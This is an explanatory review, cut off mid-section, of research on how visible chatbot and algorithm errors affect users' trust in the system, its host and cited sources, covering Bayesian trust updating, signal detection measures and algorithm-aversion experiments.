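# How visible AI mistakes change trust in the system, its host and its sources

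## Trust, reliance and what an observed error should change

Chatbots and other AI systems answer questions on the websites of shops, banks, airlines and public offices, and some of their answers are wrong. A visible error is a mistake that the user notices or hears about from someone else. Researchers study how visible errors change people's trust in the system that made them and in the organisations around it.

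Suppose a traveller asks an airline's website assistant whether the limit on liquids in hand luggage still applies. The assistant says that the airport dropped the limit last month and cites a national newspaper. Security staff then confiscate the traveller's bottle of perfume. The traveller now has reason to trust the assistant less, and perhaps the airline that put it there. The traveller may also trust the newspaper less, at least until they find out that it never reported the change.

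In this example, the airline is the host, meaning the organisation or platform through which people encounter an AI system, whether or not it built the system. The newspaper is the named source, meaning the outlet, author or institution that an answer cites or credits. Misattribution is crediting a source with something it did not say. Researchers use "spillover" for a change in trust or blame that reaches anyone other than the system that erred. Spillover can also affect other AI systems if the traveller thinks they are much alike. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) uses the term "organization-backed AI advisors" for assistants like the airline's, which users reasonably take to be informing them on the organisation's behalf.

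### Trust, reliance, scepticism and verification

Trust is an attitude, namely how far a person expects a system, an organisation or a source to be right or to act well, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its answer. Research on automation has long made this distinction, and the standard statement of it is a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*. They took from social psychology a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Because trust is an attitude, other factors can keep it from leading to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on an answer without fully trusting it, as when a traveller with a taxi waiting follows an answer they half doubt because there is nobody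 else to ask.

Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification means checking it against something other than the answer, and Blanchard and colleagues distinguish trying to verify from succeeding. A traveller who doubts the answer but packs the perfume anyway is sceptical but hasn't verified it. One who searches the web, finds a page with the same mistake and is reassured has tried to verify the answer and failed. One who leaves the perfume at home on a hunch has rejected the answer without checking it.

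Researchers measure reliance far more often than verification or scepticism. All 18 studies in the table that Blanchard and colleagues compiled examined reliance, while six examined verification and two examined scepticism. If people in such a study follow fewer answers after a warning, it is often unclear whether they checked more or gave up on the system. Records of real conversations can also miss checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) sorts users' replies to chatbots into accepting, checking and challenging, and counts as accepting anyone who carries on with the answer without visibly questioning it. That person may believe the answer, or may have looked it up in another window.

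Overreliance is following a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Lee and See give examples of each that predate chatbots. When a navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

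Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also distinguish the resolution of trust, which is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. If a person trusts an excellent system barely more than a poor one, their trust has low resolution. A third property, specificity, is whether a person trusts particular functions, such as the assistant's knowledge of luggage rules, or the system as a whole.

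### How far an error should move a reasonable user

An error is evidence about the system, so a user who sees one should lose some trust. It is harder to determine how much. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, provides a benchmark.

Describe the user's expectation by two numbers, *a* and *b*. These work like a tally of past experience, real or imagined, with *a* successes and *b* failures, which is how the survey *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) interprets them. The accuracy that the user expects is *a* / (*a* + *b*). The total, *a* + *b*, measures how firmly the user holds that expectation. Statisticians write this state of belief as Beta(*a*, *b*). After *s* right answers and *f* wrong ones, the user adds them to the tally:

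expected accuracy = (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*)

Two users can both expect the assistant to be right 90% of the time but differ in how firmly they expect it. A newcomer who has hardly used such tools holds the expectation weakly, as Beta(1.8, 0.2), equivalent to evidence from two past answers. A regular who has used the assistant for months holds it firmly, as Beta(18, 2), equivalent to evidence from twenty.

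| | Newcomer, Beta(1.8, 0.2) | Regular, Beta(18, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 90% | 90% |
| After one answer, which is wrong | 1.8 / 3 = 60% | 18 / 21 = 86% |
| After ten answers, three of them wrong | 8.8 / 12 = 73% | 25 / 30 = 83% |

Neither user has acted unreasonably, yet a single error lowers the newcomer's trust in the assistant by 30 points and the regular's by about 4. An experimenter who recorded only the size of the drop would mostly be measuring how much experience each user already had with the assistant.

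The formula also makes failures count for more than successes whenever the user expects the system to be right more often than wrong. A correct first answer raises the newcomer's expectation from 90% to 93%, while a wrong one lowers it to 60%. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) lists three regularities that earlier studies observed in trust over time: continuity (trust now depends on trust a moment ago), negativity bias (failures change trust more than successes do) and stabilisation (trust settles with experience). The plain tally reproduces all three. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) gives successes and failures separate weights and works out when failures have the greater impact. If the two weights are equal, this happens exactly when *a* is larger than *b*. So a negativity bias is a sign of overreaction only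 where it exceeds the asymmetry that the user's high expectation already produces.

To compare real people with this benchmark, we need to know how firmly each of them holds their beliefs. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right, and what their estimate would become if its next answer was right or wrong. Someone who starts at 90% and would drop to 60% after one error has a tally of two, while someone who would drop to 86% has a tally of twenty. The 240 participants then did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with an AI scripted to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. In every round they chose whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and gave a new estimate.

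Their expectations moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayesian updating would have moved them (0.52 of the distance in the main analysis). On average, they reacted too weakly to the AI's successes and failures, given how firm they had said their expectations were.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis by the same researchers, found an odd pattern behind that average. After 67.3% of rounds, the stated expectation did not move at all. Among the statements that did move, the slope against the Bayesian step was 0.949, close to the full amount. Selecting only the cases with movement is bound to raise the slope, as the researchers note, so this result does not show that people are near-perfect Bayesians whenever they pay attention. An unmoved slider may reflect an unchanged mind, or a change too small for the participant to bother reporting. A trust rating that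 stays the same after an error is therefore rather weak evidence that trust did not change.

Expectations also carried over from one task to the next. A participant whose expectations were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict because the assistant was the same throughout and success at one task can be some evidence about another. Still, people appear to rely on such evidence more than they should. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low specificity.

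The benchmark gives every error the same weight, although an error on an easy question might reveal more about a system than one on a hard question. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected users to react that way but found no significant difference in how much they would pay to use the tool. The benchmark also assumes that the system's accuracy holds steady, but an update can change it overnight. Finally, it yields only an expected accuracy, while the decision to rely on a system also depends on the consequences of an error. An assistant that is right 83% of the time may be accurate enough for choosing a restaurant but not nearly enough for a dose of medicine, so a user can reasonably stop relying on it after a small fall in trust.

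It also concerns the assistant alone. For the airline, the wrong answer about liquids is instead evidence of how carefully the company chose, tested and supervised the tool. It is not evidence about the newspaper, which never printed the claim. But the traveller cannot tell whether the newspaper was misquoted or mistaken until somebody looks for the article. Before then, it is reasonable to divide the doubt between the assistant and the newspaper. Once the traveller knows that no such article exists, they should trust the newspaper as much as before.

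### Errors that users miss, and errors that they imagine

All of this assumes that users notice the errors. Suppose the assistant again gets three of ten answers wrong, but the user notices only one of the three. The user then counts nine apparent successes and one failure. The newcomer ends at 10.8 / 12 and the regular at 27 / 30, which are both 90%. Both have updated correctly on what they saw, but they still overestimate the assistant's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

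How many errors a user notices depends partly on what the answer gives them to check. Biswas and Lin give the example of an assistant that cites an agency's "official notice" for a deadline without linking to it. In the conversations they studied, 31.9% of the relevant chatbot answers invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The records do not preserve every source a user could have seen on screen, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, a reader who gets a newspaper's name but no link has to find the article themselves, and many misattributions must go unnoticed for that reason.

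Users can also see errors that are not there. People often can't check an answer and judge it by whether it fits what they already think. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes a model of this by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which each claim from a source changes both the hearer's belief in the claim and their trust in the source. If the assistant tells our newcomer something they thought had a 10% chance of being true, then by Olsson's equations their belief in it rises to 50%, and the accuracy they expect of the assistant falls from 90% to 77%. This happens before anyone has checked the claim, so the assistant can lose trust by giving a correct but surprising answer.

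This makes the effect of "obvious" mistakes hard to measure. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied how people revised their judgements after seeing an AI's recommendation. It counted an obvious mistake when all participants agreed with each other and the AI disagreed, or when a participant was already close to certain and hardly moved in response to the AI. After such an event, participants revised their judgement on the next task in 10.7% of cases, against 22.0% otherwise. This gap overstates the effect, because people who seldom listen to the AI are also the ones who produce such events. With the person, the round and the starting judgement held constant, the chance of any revision fell by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero, though movement towards the AI's recommendation still dropped slightly.

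### Calibrated and blanket distrust

If the airline put a warning above the chat window and travellers then followed fewer of the assistant's answers, the benefit would depend on which answers they stopped following. Travellers with calibrated distrust would reject wrong answers more often while still accepting right ones, whereas those with blanket distrust would reject both more often.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can tell these apart. It separates how well a person distinguishes two kinds of thing from how readily the person says yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who must catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built on their approach to study how people take AI advice. Two rates go in. The hit rate is the share of right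 answers that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Two measures come out:

- Sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate). At zero, the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all.
- Response threshold, *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]. Below zero the person leans towards accepting, and above zero towards rejecting.

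Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a normal curve.

Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time, and users who set its answer aside are right half the time. Without a warning, users accept 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, they get 72 correct by accepting a right answer. They set aside 14 answers, 8 right and 6 wrong, and get 7 of those questions correct on their own, for a total of 79. The table adds two possible warnings.

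| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 70% | 79% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Blunt warning | 70% | 50% | 73% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Targeted warning | 88% | 40% | 81% | 1.43 | −0.46 |

The blunt warning cuts overreliance by 20 points but leaves users with more wrong decisions than before, so reporting only the drop in overreliance would make the warning look like a success. The assistant gives four right answers for every wrong one, so a one-point drop in acceptance of right answers cancels a four-point drop in acceptance of wrong ones. The targeted warning lowers acceptance of right answers by two points and of wrong answers by thirty. The unwarned users in the first row are correct slightly less often than the 80% they would reach by accepting every answer.

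These results depend on how accurate people are without the AI. If users were right 80% of the time when they set aside the AI's answer, they would make 83% correct decisions with or without the blunt warning. If they were right more often than that, the warning would help. Berger and colleagues derive from their model that being ready to accept the AI's answers helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. A warning that helps experts may therefore harm beginners who use the same assistant.

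Data on real advice-taking show why both measures are necessary. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets containing over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, the person switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. This gives a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a threshold of about 0.63, which indicates a strong tendency to reject the AI's answer. They compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke the tie. That person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.48 and a threshold of about −0.31.

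The calculation is rough because it uses rates averaged over very different tasks, but it suggests that the two arrangements were about equally poor at separating good advice from bad and differed mainly in how often the AI's answer prevailed. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the tie-break procedure did 4.45 percentage points better.

### Why people might overreact

In experiments on algorithm aversion, people choose a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Psychologists have two main explanations for why seeing a mistake has this effect.

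One idea is that people expect machines to be perfect. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast the ranks of the 50 US states, with a statistical model as the alternative. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank an average of 30.4 states exactly right, or 61%. It got six right, or 12%. Participants also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 16.7 right, while human forecasters got 2.2.

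After watching the model at work, participants expected it to get about 15 states exactly right, half as many as before but still more than twice the number it actually got right. Their lower expectation was more accurate, so it is hard to call it an overreaction. The mistake many of them made was to then bet on their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's.

Researchers on automation call this outlook the perfect automation schema. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* introduced a questionnaire for it with two parts, high expectations and all-or-none thinking (the idea that a machine either works or is broken). All-or-none thinking can be expressed in the tally. A user with Beta(0.09, 0.01) also expects 90% accuracy, but thinks the machine either nearly always works or nearly always fails. A single error lowers this user's expected accuracy from 90%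 to 8%. The user has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but from a bad starting point. If many people think like this, telling them the system's error rate beforehand should help more than urging them to forgive errors afterwards.

However, the wish for perfection cannot fully explain why people turn away from a model after seeing it err. In every condition of the state-ranking studies, participants thought the model more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast, even where few of them chose it. In the larger of those studies, seeing the model err reduced the share who bet on it from 63% to 55% even among participants who thought it more likely than themselves to be perfect.

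Other researchers dispute the schema itself. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues describe the evidence for it as contradictory. They used a simulated X-ray task in which some participants believed their adviser was an AI, others an expert and others a novice. Rieger, Manzey and colleagues have since proposed an *imperfect* automation schema, in which trust falls after a failure and slowly recovers in the same way for AI and human advisers, but is lower for the AI throughout. If they are right, a low trust rating for an AI after an error may not reflect the error. Only a study that measures trust beforehand and includes a human adviser who makes the same mistake can show that the error reduces trust in the AI more.

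The other explanation is that people believe machines cannot learn from their mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with a human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). For learning from mistakes, the averages ranged from 3.67 to 3.91, in favour of the human, although the same people rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and at weighing information consistently. If people think a forecaster cannot learn, they have more reason to treat its past errors as a guide to its future ones. That reasoning is sound for a fixed statistical formula, but the capacity to learn is a reason to prefer the human only if learning makes up the difference in accuracy. In these studies, the human forecasts contained 13% to 97% more error than the model's.

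If this belief does drive people away, evidence of learning should bring some of them back. Reich, Kaju and Maglio's *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people trusted an algorithm more once they had seen clearly that it could learn from past mistakes. Just labelling an algorithm as "learning" may be enough. In the five studies of *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), 1,167 participants with money at stake used algorithms with that label more in financial and healthcare tasks. In signal detection terms, the label most likely lowers people's threshold for accepting the algorithm's advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. This helps only where the algorithm is better than they are.

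## Experiments with forecasting algorithms

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. They wanted to know why people so often reject statistical models that forecast better than humans, and suspected that seeing a model make mistakes was part of the reason. Each of the 2,367 participants had to bet a bonus on the forecasts of either a model or a human. Some had first seen the model, the human or both make forecasts, and others had seen neither.

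### The 2015 experiments

In three of the experiments, participants played the role of an admissions officer at a business school. The applicants were real past students. Participants saw each applicant's test scores, interview and essay quality, work experience and a few other facts. They then predicted the student's percentile among classmates on a measure of success that combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years later. They also learned that analysts had built a statistical model from the same kinds of data on hundreds of earlier students.

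In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 361 people into four groups:

- The control group saw no forecasts.
- The human group made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the correct answer after each.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the correct answer.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw their own answer, the model's answer and the correct one.

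All participants then chose once, for ten more applicants, whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Participants had to make their own forecasts either way, so choosing the model saved them no effort.

*An example data analysis* reanalyzes the published data and reports how many participants in each group chose the model. The table lists those shares alongside the participants' ratings and estimates from the original paper. A "hit" is a forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

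| | Control | Human | Model | Model-and-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model | 65% | 63% | 26% | 23% |
| Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Confidence in themselves (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Estimated hits by the model | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% |
| Estimated hits by themselves | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% |

Of the people who had seen the model perform, 24% bet on it, compared with 64% of those who had not. Seeing their own mistakes made almost no difference. Of the people who had seen their own results, 43% bet on the model, compared with 45% of those who had not.

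The model forecast better than the participants, but neither forecast well. In the model-and-human group, the model missed by 23.1 percentiles on average and the participants by 26.7. Answering "50" for every student would give an average error of about 25 if the students were spread evenly over the percentiles.

The model forecast better than 61 of the 90 participants in that group. It didn't beat everyone because 15 forecasts are a small sample. The significance tests that Dietvorst and colleagues report imply that 19 of those 61 people (31%) bet on the model, compared with 2 of the other 29 (7%). So participants paid attention to who had forecast better, but even those who had just seen the model beat them were only half as likely to choose it as people who had seen nothing.

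The other experiments varied the task, the pay and the human forecaster. In two state-ranking studies, 410 and 1,036 people recruited online ranked the states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's advantage was much larger than in the first experiment, with an average error of about 4 ranks against more than 8 for the participants. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, but the effect was smaller. The published test statistics imply that the model-and-human group chose the model at most 13 and 16 percentage points less often than people who had not seen it perform, against 41 points in the first experiment. In the smaller study, the difference was no longer statistically significant among participants who had seen the model outperform the human. The larger study was run as a replication because some similar earlier studies had given weaker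 results.

In another experiment, people chose between the model and a stranger, an earlier participant whose forecasts they inherited. The effect appeared again, with a gap of at most 24 points. People seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although this compares two separate experiments. In the remaining experiment, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied the pay. Fewer people chose the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles was enough to earn the dollar. This easier target raised their confidence in themselves (3.20, against 2.67 under the other pay rules) but left their confidence in the model about the same.

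### Whether confidence falls faster for the algorithm

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In the four experiments that varied what people saw, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it by 0.17 to 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human by 0 to 0.18 points, and the drop was statistically significant only when the human was a stranger.

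The phrase "the same mistake" is slightly imprecise, because the two forecasters made different mistakes. The human's were larger on average, which makes the contrast more striking. But confidence in the model also started higher, so it could fall further. In the first experiment, people began with more confidence in the model than in themselves, and those who saw both forecasters' results ended with almost equal confidence in the two. In the larger airline experiment, people still had more confidence in the model afterwards, at 3.36 against 2.90.

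Participants also knew their own judgement from long experience but had no experience with this model. By the Bayesian benchmark, a firmly held expectation should move less than a weak one, so part of the difference could be reasonable. Comparing the model with a stranger is better because participants had no history with either. In that comparison, confidence fell by about 0.42 points for the model and 0.18 for the human, though participants may still have felt that they knew roughly how well people do at such tasks.

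Lower confidence in the model only partly explained the choices. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet their bonus on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. They apparently had to believe the model was clearly better before they would choose it.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, used four experiments to test whether people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can correct it. In the first, 288 people predicted 20 high school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. All of them learned that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those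 who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference to how many people chose the model. In a later experiment with 816 people, 71% chose it when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2, compared with 47% when they could not adjust the forecasts at all. People with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by only 5.0 percentiles on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by only 1.3.

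In both experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts did better, mainly because more of them used the model. Allowing corrections of any size was riskier. In an airline version with 1,040 people, letting participants overrule ten forecasts raised use of the model from 47% to 77% but didn't improve accuracy, because those who overruled the model often made large changes.

Participants in these three experiments knew the model's average error but had not watched it fail. The fourth experiment, with 818 people, comes closer to testing the effect of a visible error. Everyone first made ten forecasts with the model. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, and the others could adjust them, either by up to 10 percentiles or freely. Then everyone learned how far off their forecasts had been. Only the people who could not adjust the forecasts became significantly less satisfied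 with the process and less confident in it. When everyone chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust were willing to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not.

Dietvorst and colleagues interpret this as greater tolerance of error, but they also mention another explanation that their design leaves open. The people who could not adjust the model's forecasts only saw its numbers and never made a forecast themselves, so they may not have realised how hard the task was. Those who adjusted the forecasts had tried the task, and the final error was partly their own. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from having control and how much from attempting the task.

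### Algorithm appreciation

A few years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. The measure was the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

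Weight of advice measures how far people move their estimate towards the advice they receive, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, and those who believed it came from other people moved 30%. The pattern was similar for predicting the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and even for predicting whether one person would find another attractive (38% against 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to rely more on the advice from other people.

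Logg and colleagues also used the airline task from the 2015 paper, but without showing participants a track record. Among participants choosing between the model and another person, 88% bet on the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. Overconfidence in one's own judgement therefore explains part of what looks like distrust of algorithms. Such overconfidence may be a bigger problem among experts. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants.

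These results are consistent with the 2015 experiments, where people in the control group, who had seen no errors, also mostly chose the model. Logg and colleagues point out that many later authors cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although it concerns what happens after people see one err. People can appreciate algorithms and still rely on them too little. In a further experiment, 671 participants moved their estimates only 34% of the way towards the answer of an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. They would have been most accurate by adopting its answer outright.

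### Bad advice from a human and from a machine

The airline and business-school studies let two forecasters err at their natural rates. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) ran a cleaner test, in which a person or a computer gave the same bad advice. Participants completed 14 scheduling tasks with advice from one or the other, and the advice for the seventh task was bad. Overall, people used the computer's advice about as much as the person's, but after the bad advice, their use of the computer's advice fell significantly more. Participants also felt they had much more in common with the human adviser, even though they had no relationship with either.

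People can react more harshly to an automated adviser's mistakes when it has replaced a human. In the doctoral dissertation *Mortal Versus Machine*, Prahl (2018) ran 20 forecasting rounds and replaced the adviser after the tenth. People initially used an automated adviser more if it had replaced a human than if it had replaced another machine. After it gave bad advice, however, they used it less and rated the quality of its advice lower than they did for a machine that had replaced a machine. Prahl attributes this to contrast, since someone who has just worked with a fallible human may notice a machine's imperfections more.

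Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) found in *Watch Me Improve* that, on a task with objective answers, people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not yet know. A difference appeared once people had become familiar with advisers that made errors, and it disappeared again if the adviser visibly improved. This agrees with the experiments by Reich, Kaju and Maglio on algorithms that learn from past mistakes. It also suggests that users react to what they think an error implies about the next answer, not just to the error itself.

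Not everyone reacts this way. Logg and colleagues cite 1999 work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred arguments from a computerised "expert system" to the same arguments from a human, even after seeing the system err.

### Pooled results

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes comparing people's responses to AI and to humans. Across 76,142 participants, they found a small average aversion to AI of d = −0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The size of the aversion depended on what the researchers called the AI and what it was for, and Zehnle and colleagues argue that it is changing fast and often reflects how researchers study it. Only 67 of the effects measured behaviour.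 The rest measured what people said, including their ratings and intentions, so the average is a better measure of trust than of reliance.

Lu, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, and seven co-authors combined 163 studies to try to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 findings. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes this second large analysis. The researchers propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for the decision to treat them as individuals. When either condition fails, people prefer the human, by about half a standard deviation (d = −0.50, 95% CI −0.63 to −0.37). Forecasting airline traffic meets both conditions, while choosing a therapist probably fails the second. The preference for AI was also stronger in what people said than in what they did.

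*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on interventions to reduce algorithm aversion and found an overall benefit, with an effect size of 0.23. This is modest compared with the increase from 32% to 76% in the first adjustable-forecast experiment.

None of these averages isolates the effect of seeing an error. They measure a general preference, so they can include studies in which people only say whether they would rather have a doctor or a computer, whatever they have or haven't seen the computer do. The best evidence here that the same mistake reduces trust in an algorithm more than trust in a human comes from individual experiments that include both an error and a human comparison. The effect runs in the same direction in the 2015 studies, in Prahl and Van Swol, and in Berger, Adam and colleagues, but its size varies a great deal, even within the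 2015 paper.

### When leaving the algorithm is a mistake

The title of the 2015 paper says that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms after seeing them err. The word is fair in money terms, because in the first experiment the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own forecasts. But a choice that earns less can still be reasonable given the evidence a person had, and the four groups had different evidence.

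People who watched only the model estimated that it would hit 28% of the time and that they would hit 33% of the time, so it made sense for them to bet on themselves. Bayes' rule could have led them to the same choice. Suppose someone starts with the control group's estimates, 47% for the model and 37% for themselves, and holds each as firmly as if it came from ten past forecasts. If they then watch the model make 15 forecasts and hit at its real rate of 18%, their estimate for the model should drop to 29%. Their estimate for themselves should stay at 37%, because they have learned nothing about their own accuracy, so they should switch to betting on themselves.

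The 37% figure is the error in this case. The participants' real rate was 14%, but nobody had shown them that, so they lacked a realistic opinion of the alternative.

People who saw both records had less justification for betting on themselves. Starting from the same estimates, they should have lowered the model's hit rate to 29% and their own to 23%, and still bet on the model. On average they estimated a higher hit rate for the model (37%) than for themselves (32%), yet 77% of them bet on themselves. They gave these estimates after betting, when one might expect people to favor the option they had picked, so the mismatch is hard to explain away. However, the gap between the estimates is small, and about a third of this group had seen no advantage for the model in their own 15 rounds. The rest do seem to have avoided the model "erroneously".

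The participants may have wanted something other than a low average error. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes later experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti that support this. People were more sensitive to the difference between a perfect forecast and a near miss than to the difference between a bad forecast and a slightly worse one. Given two models with equal average performance, they preferred the one with the better chance of being almost exactly right, even though it was also more likely to be far off. As a task became less predictable, more of them chose their own forecasts over an algorithm that was following the best possible strategy.

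This preference for long shots can be sensible if only a near-perfect answer is useful, but it does not justify participants' choices in the 2015 experiments. The pay there already favoured long shots, since a forecast that missed by 40 percentiles earned no less than one that missed by 6, and the model still earned more. The two sets of findings are also in some tension, because Dietvorst and Bharti's participants thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect, whereas the 2015 participants thought the model's were.

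People have a better reason to abandon an algorithm's forecast when they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. The airline model used figures from 2006 to 2010 to forecast 2011. A forecaster who knew that an airline had just closed its hub in a state would have had good grounds to override the model there. In their adjustable-forecast paper, Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large changes to algorithmic forecasts reduced error, while their small changes did not help. Experts probably make large changes when they know something specific, while small changes may be little more than tinkering. Participants in the 2015 experiments saw the same data as the model, so they had hardly any such knowledge.

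Leaving an algorithm after an error is reasonable when the person has a better alternative and some evidence that it is better, or when the error reveals a weakness that will affect the next case. It is a mistake when the alternative has the same weakness and the person has not checked for it. The business-school experiment suggests that checking may not be enough to stop many people from making this mistake, but it also shows that a record of the algorithm's errors means little without a record of the person's own errors to compare it with.

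### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot user must similarly decide whether to keep using a system that has just been wrong. The forecasting experiments give good reason to expect that a visible error will reduce reliance, that people who have seen no errors may start out rather trusting, and that users' confidence in themselves will affect the outcome as much as their opinion of the system. The experiments are a poor basis for predicting the size of the effect.

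No forecaster could have placed every student exactly, so some error was unavoidable, and a forecast could be wrong by a little or a lot. A chatbot that invents a refund rule, by contrast, gets a knowable fact wrong, and a user may reasonably take that as a sign of a deeper fault. Participants also saw the correct answer after every forecast, while chatbot users often don't see it.

In addition, participants could always make their own forecast from the same facts, while someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax form may have no answer of their own and must search, phone someone or give up. Chatbot users can also edit an answer, ask again or use only half of it. This makes them more like the participants who could adjust the model's forecasts, and those participants were more forgiving. The severe reactions in 2015 came from people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or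 reject them.

The same all-or-nothing bet makes it impossible to tell calibrated distrust from blanket distrust, because participants had to accept or reject all ten of the model's forecasts together, good and bad.

The experiments also did not measure trust in the host. Participants heard that the admissions office had created the model, and then saw its forecasts miss by more than 20 percentiles on average. The researchers asked how confident participants were in the model and in the human forecaster, but not what they thought of the admissions office.

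## Experiments on the number, kind and order of errors

The forecasting experiments mostly compared people who had seen a model err with people who had not. A company that cannot remove every error from its assistant also needs to know which errors reduce trust the most, and whether later good answers restore it.

### One, three or five failures

Anthis and colleagues studied this with an AI tool that turns a written description into a diagram. First, 577 US adults watched ten demonstrations. Each showed a sketch of the diagram an imaginary user wanted and the user's prompt. Participants guessed, for 10 cents, whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork or similar complication. The researchers planted one, three or five failures, either among the simplest diagrams or among the most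 complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool got it right. They named the most they would pay, a computer drew a random price, and they bought at that price if it was no higher than their bid. The bid affected whether they bought but not the price, so it was best to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them. Participants didn't learn how their own attempts had gone until the end, so the bids reflect what they had seen in the demonstrations.

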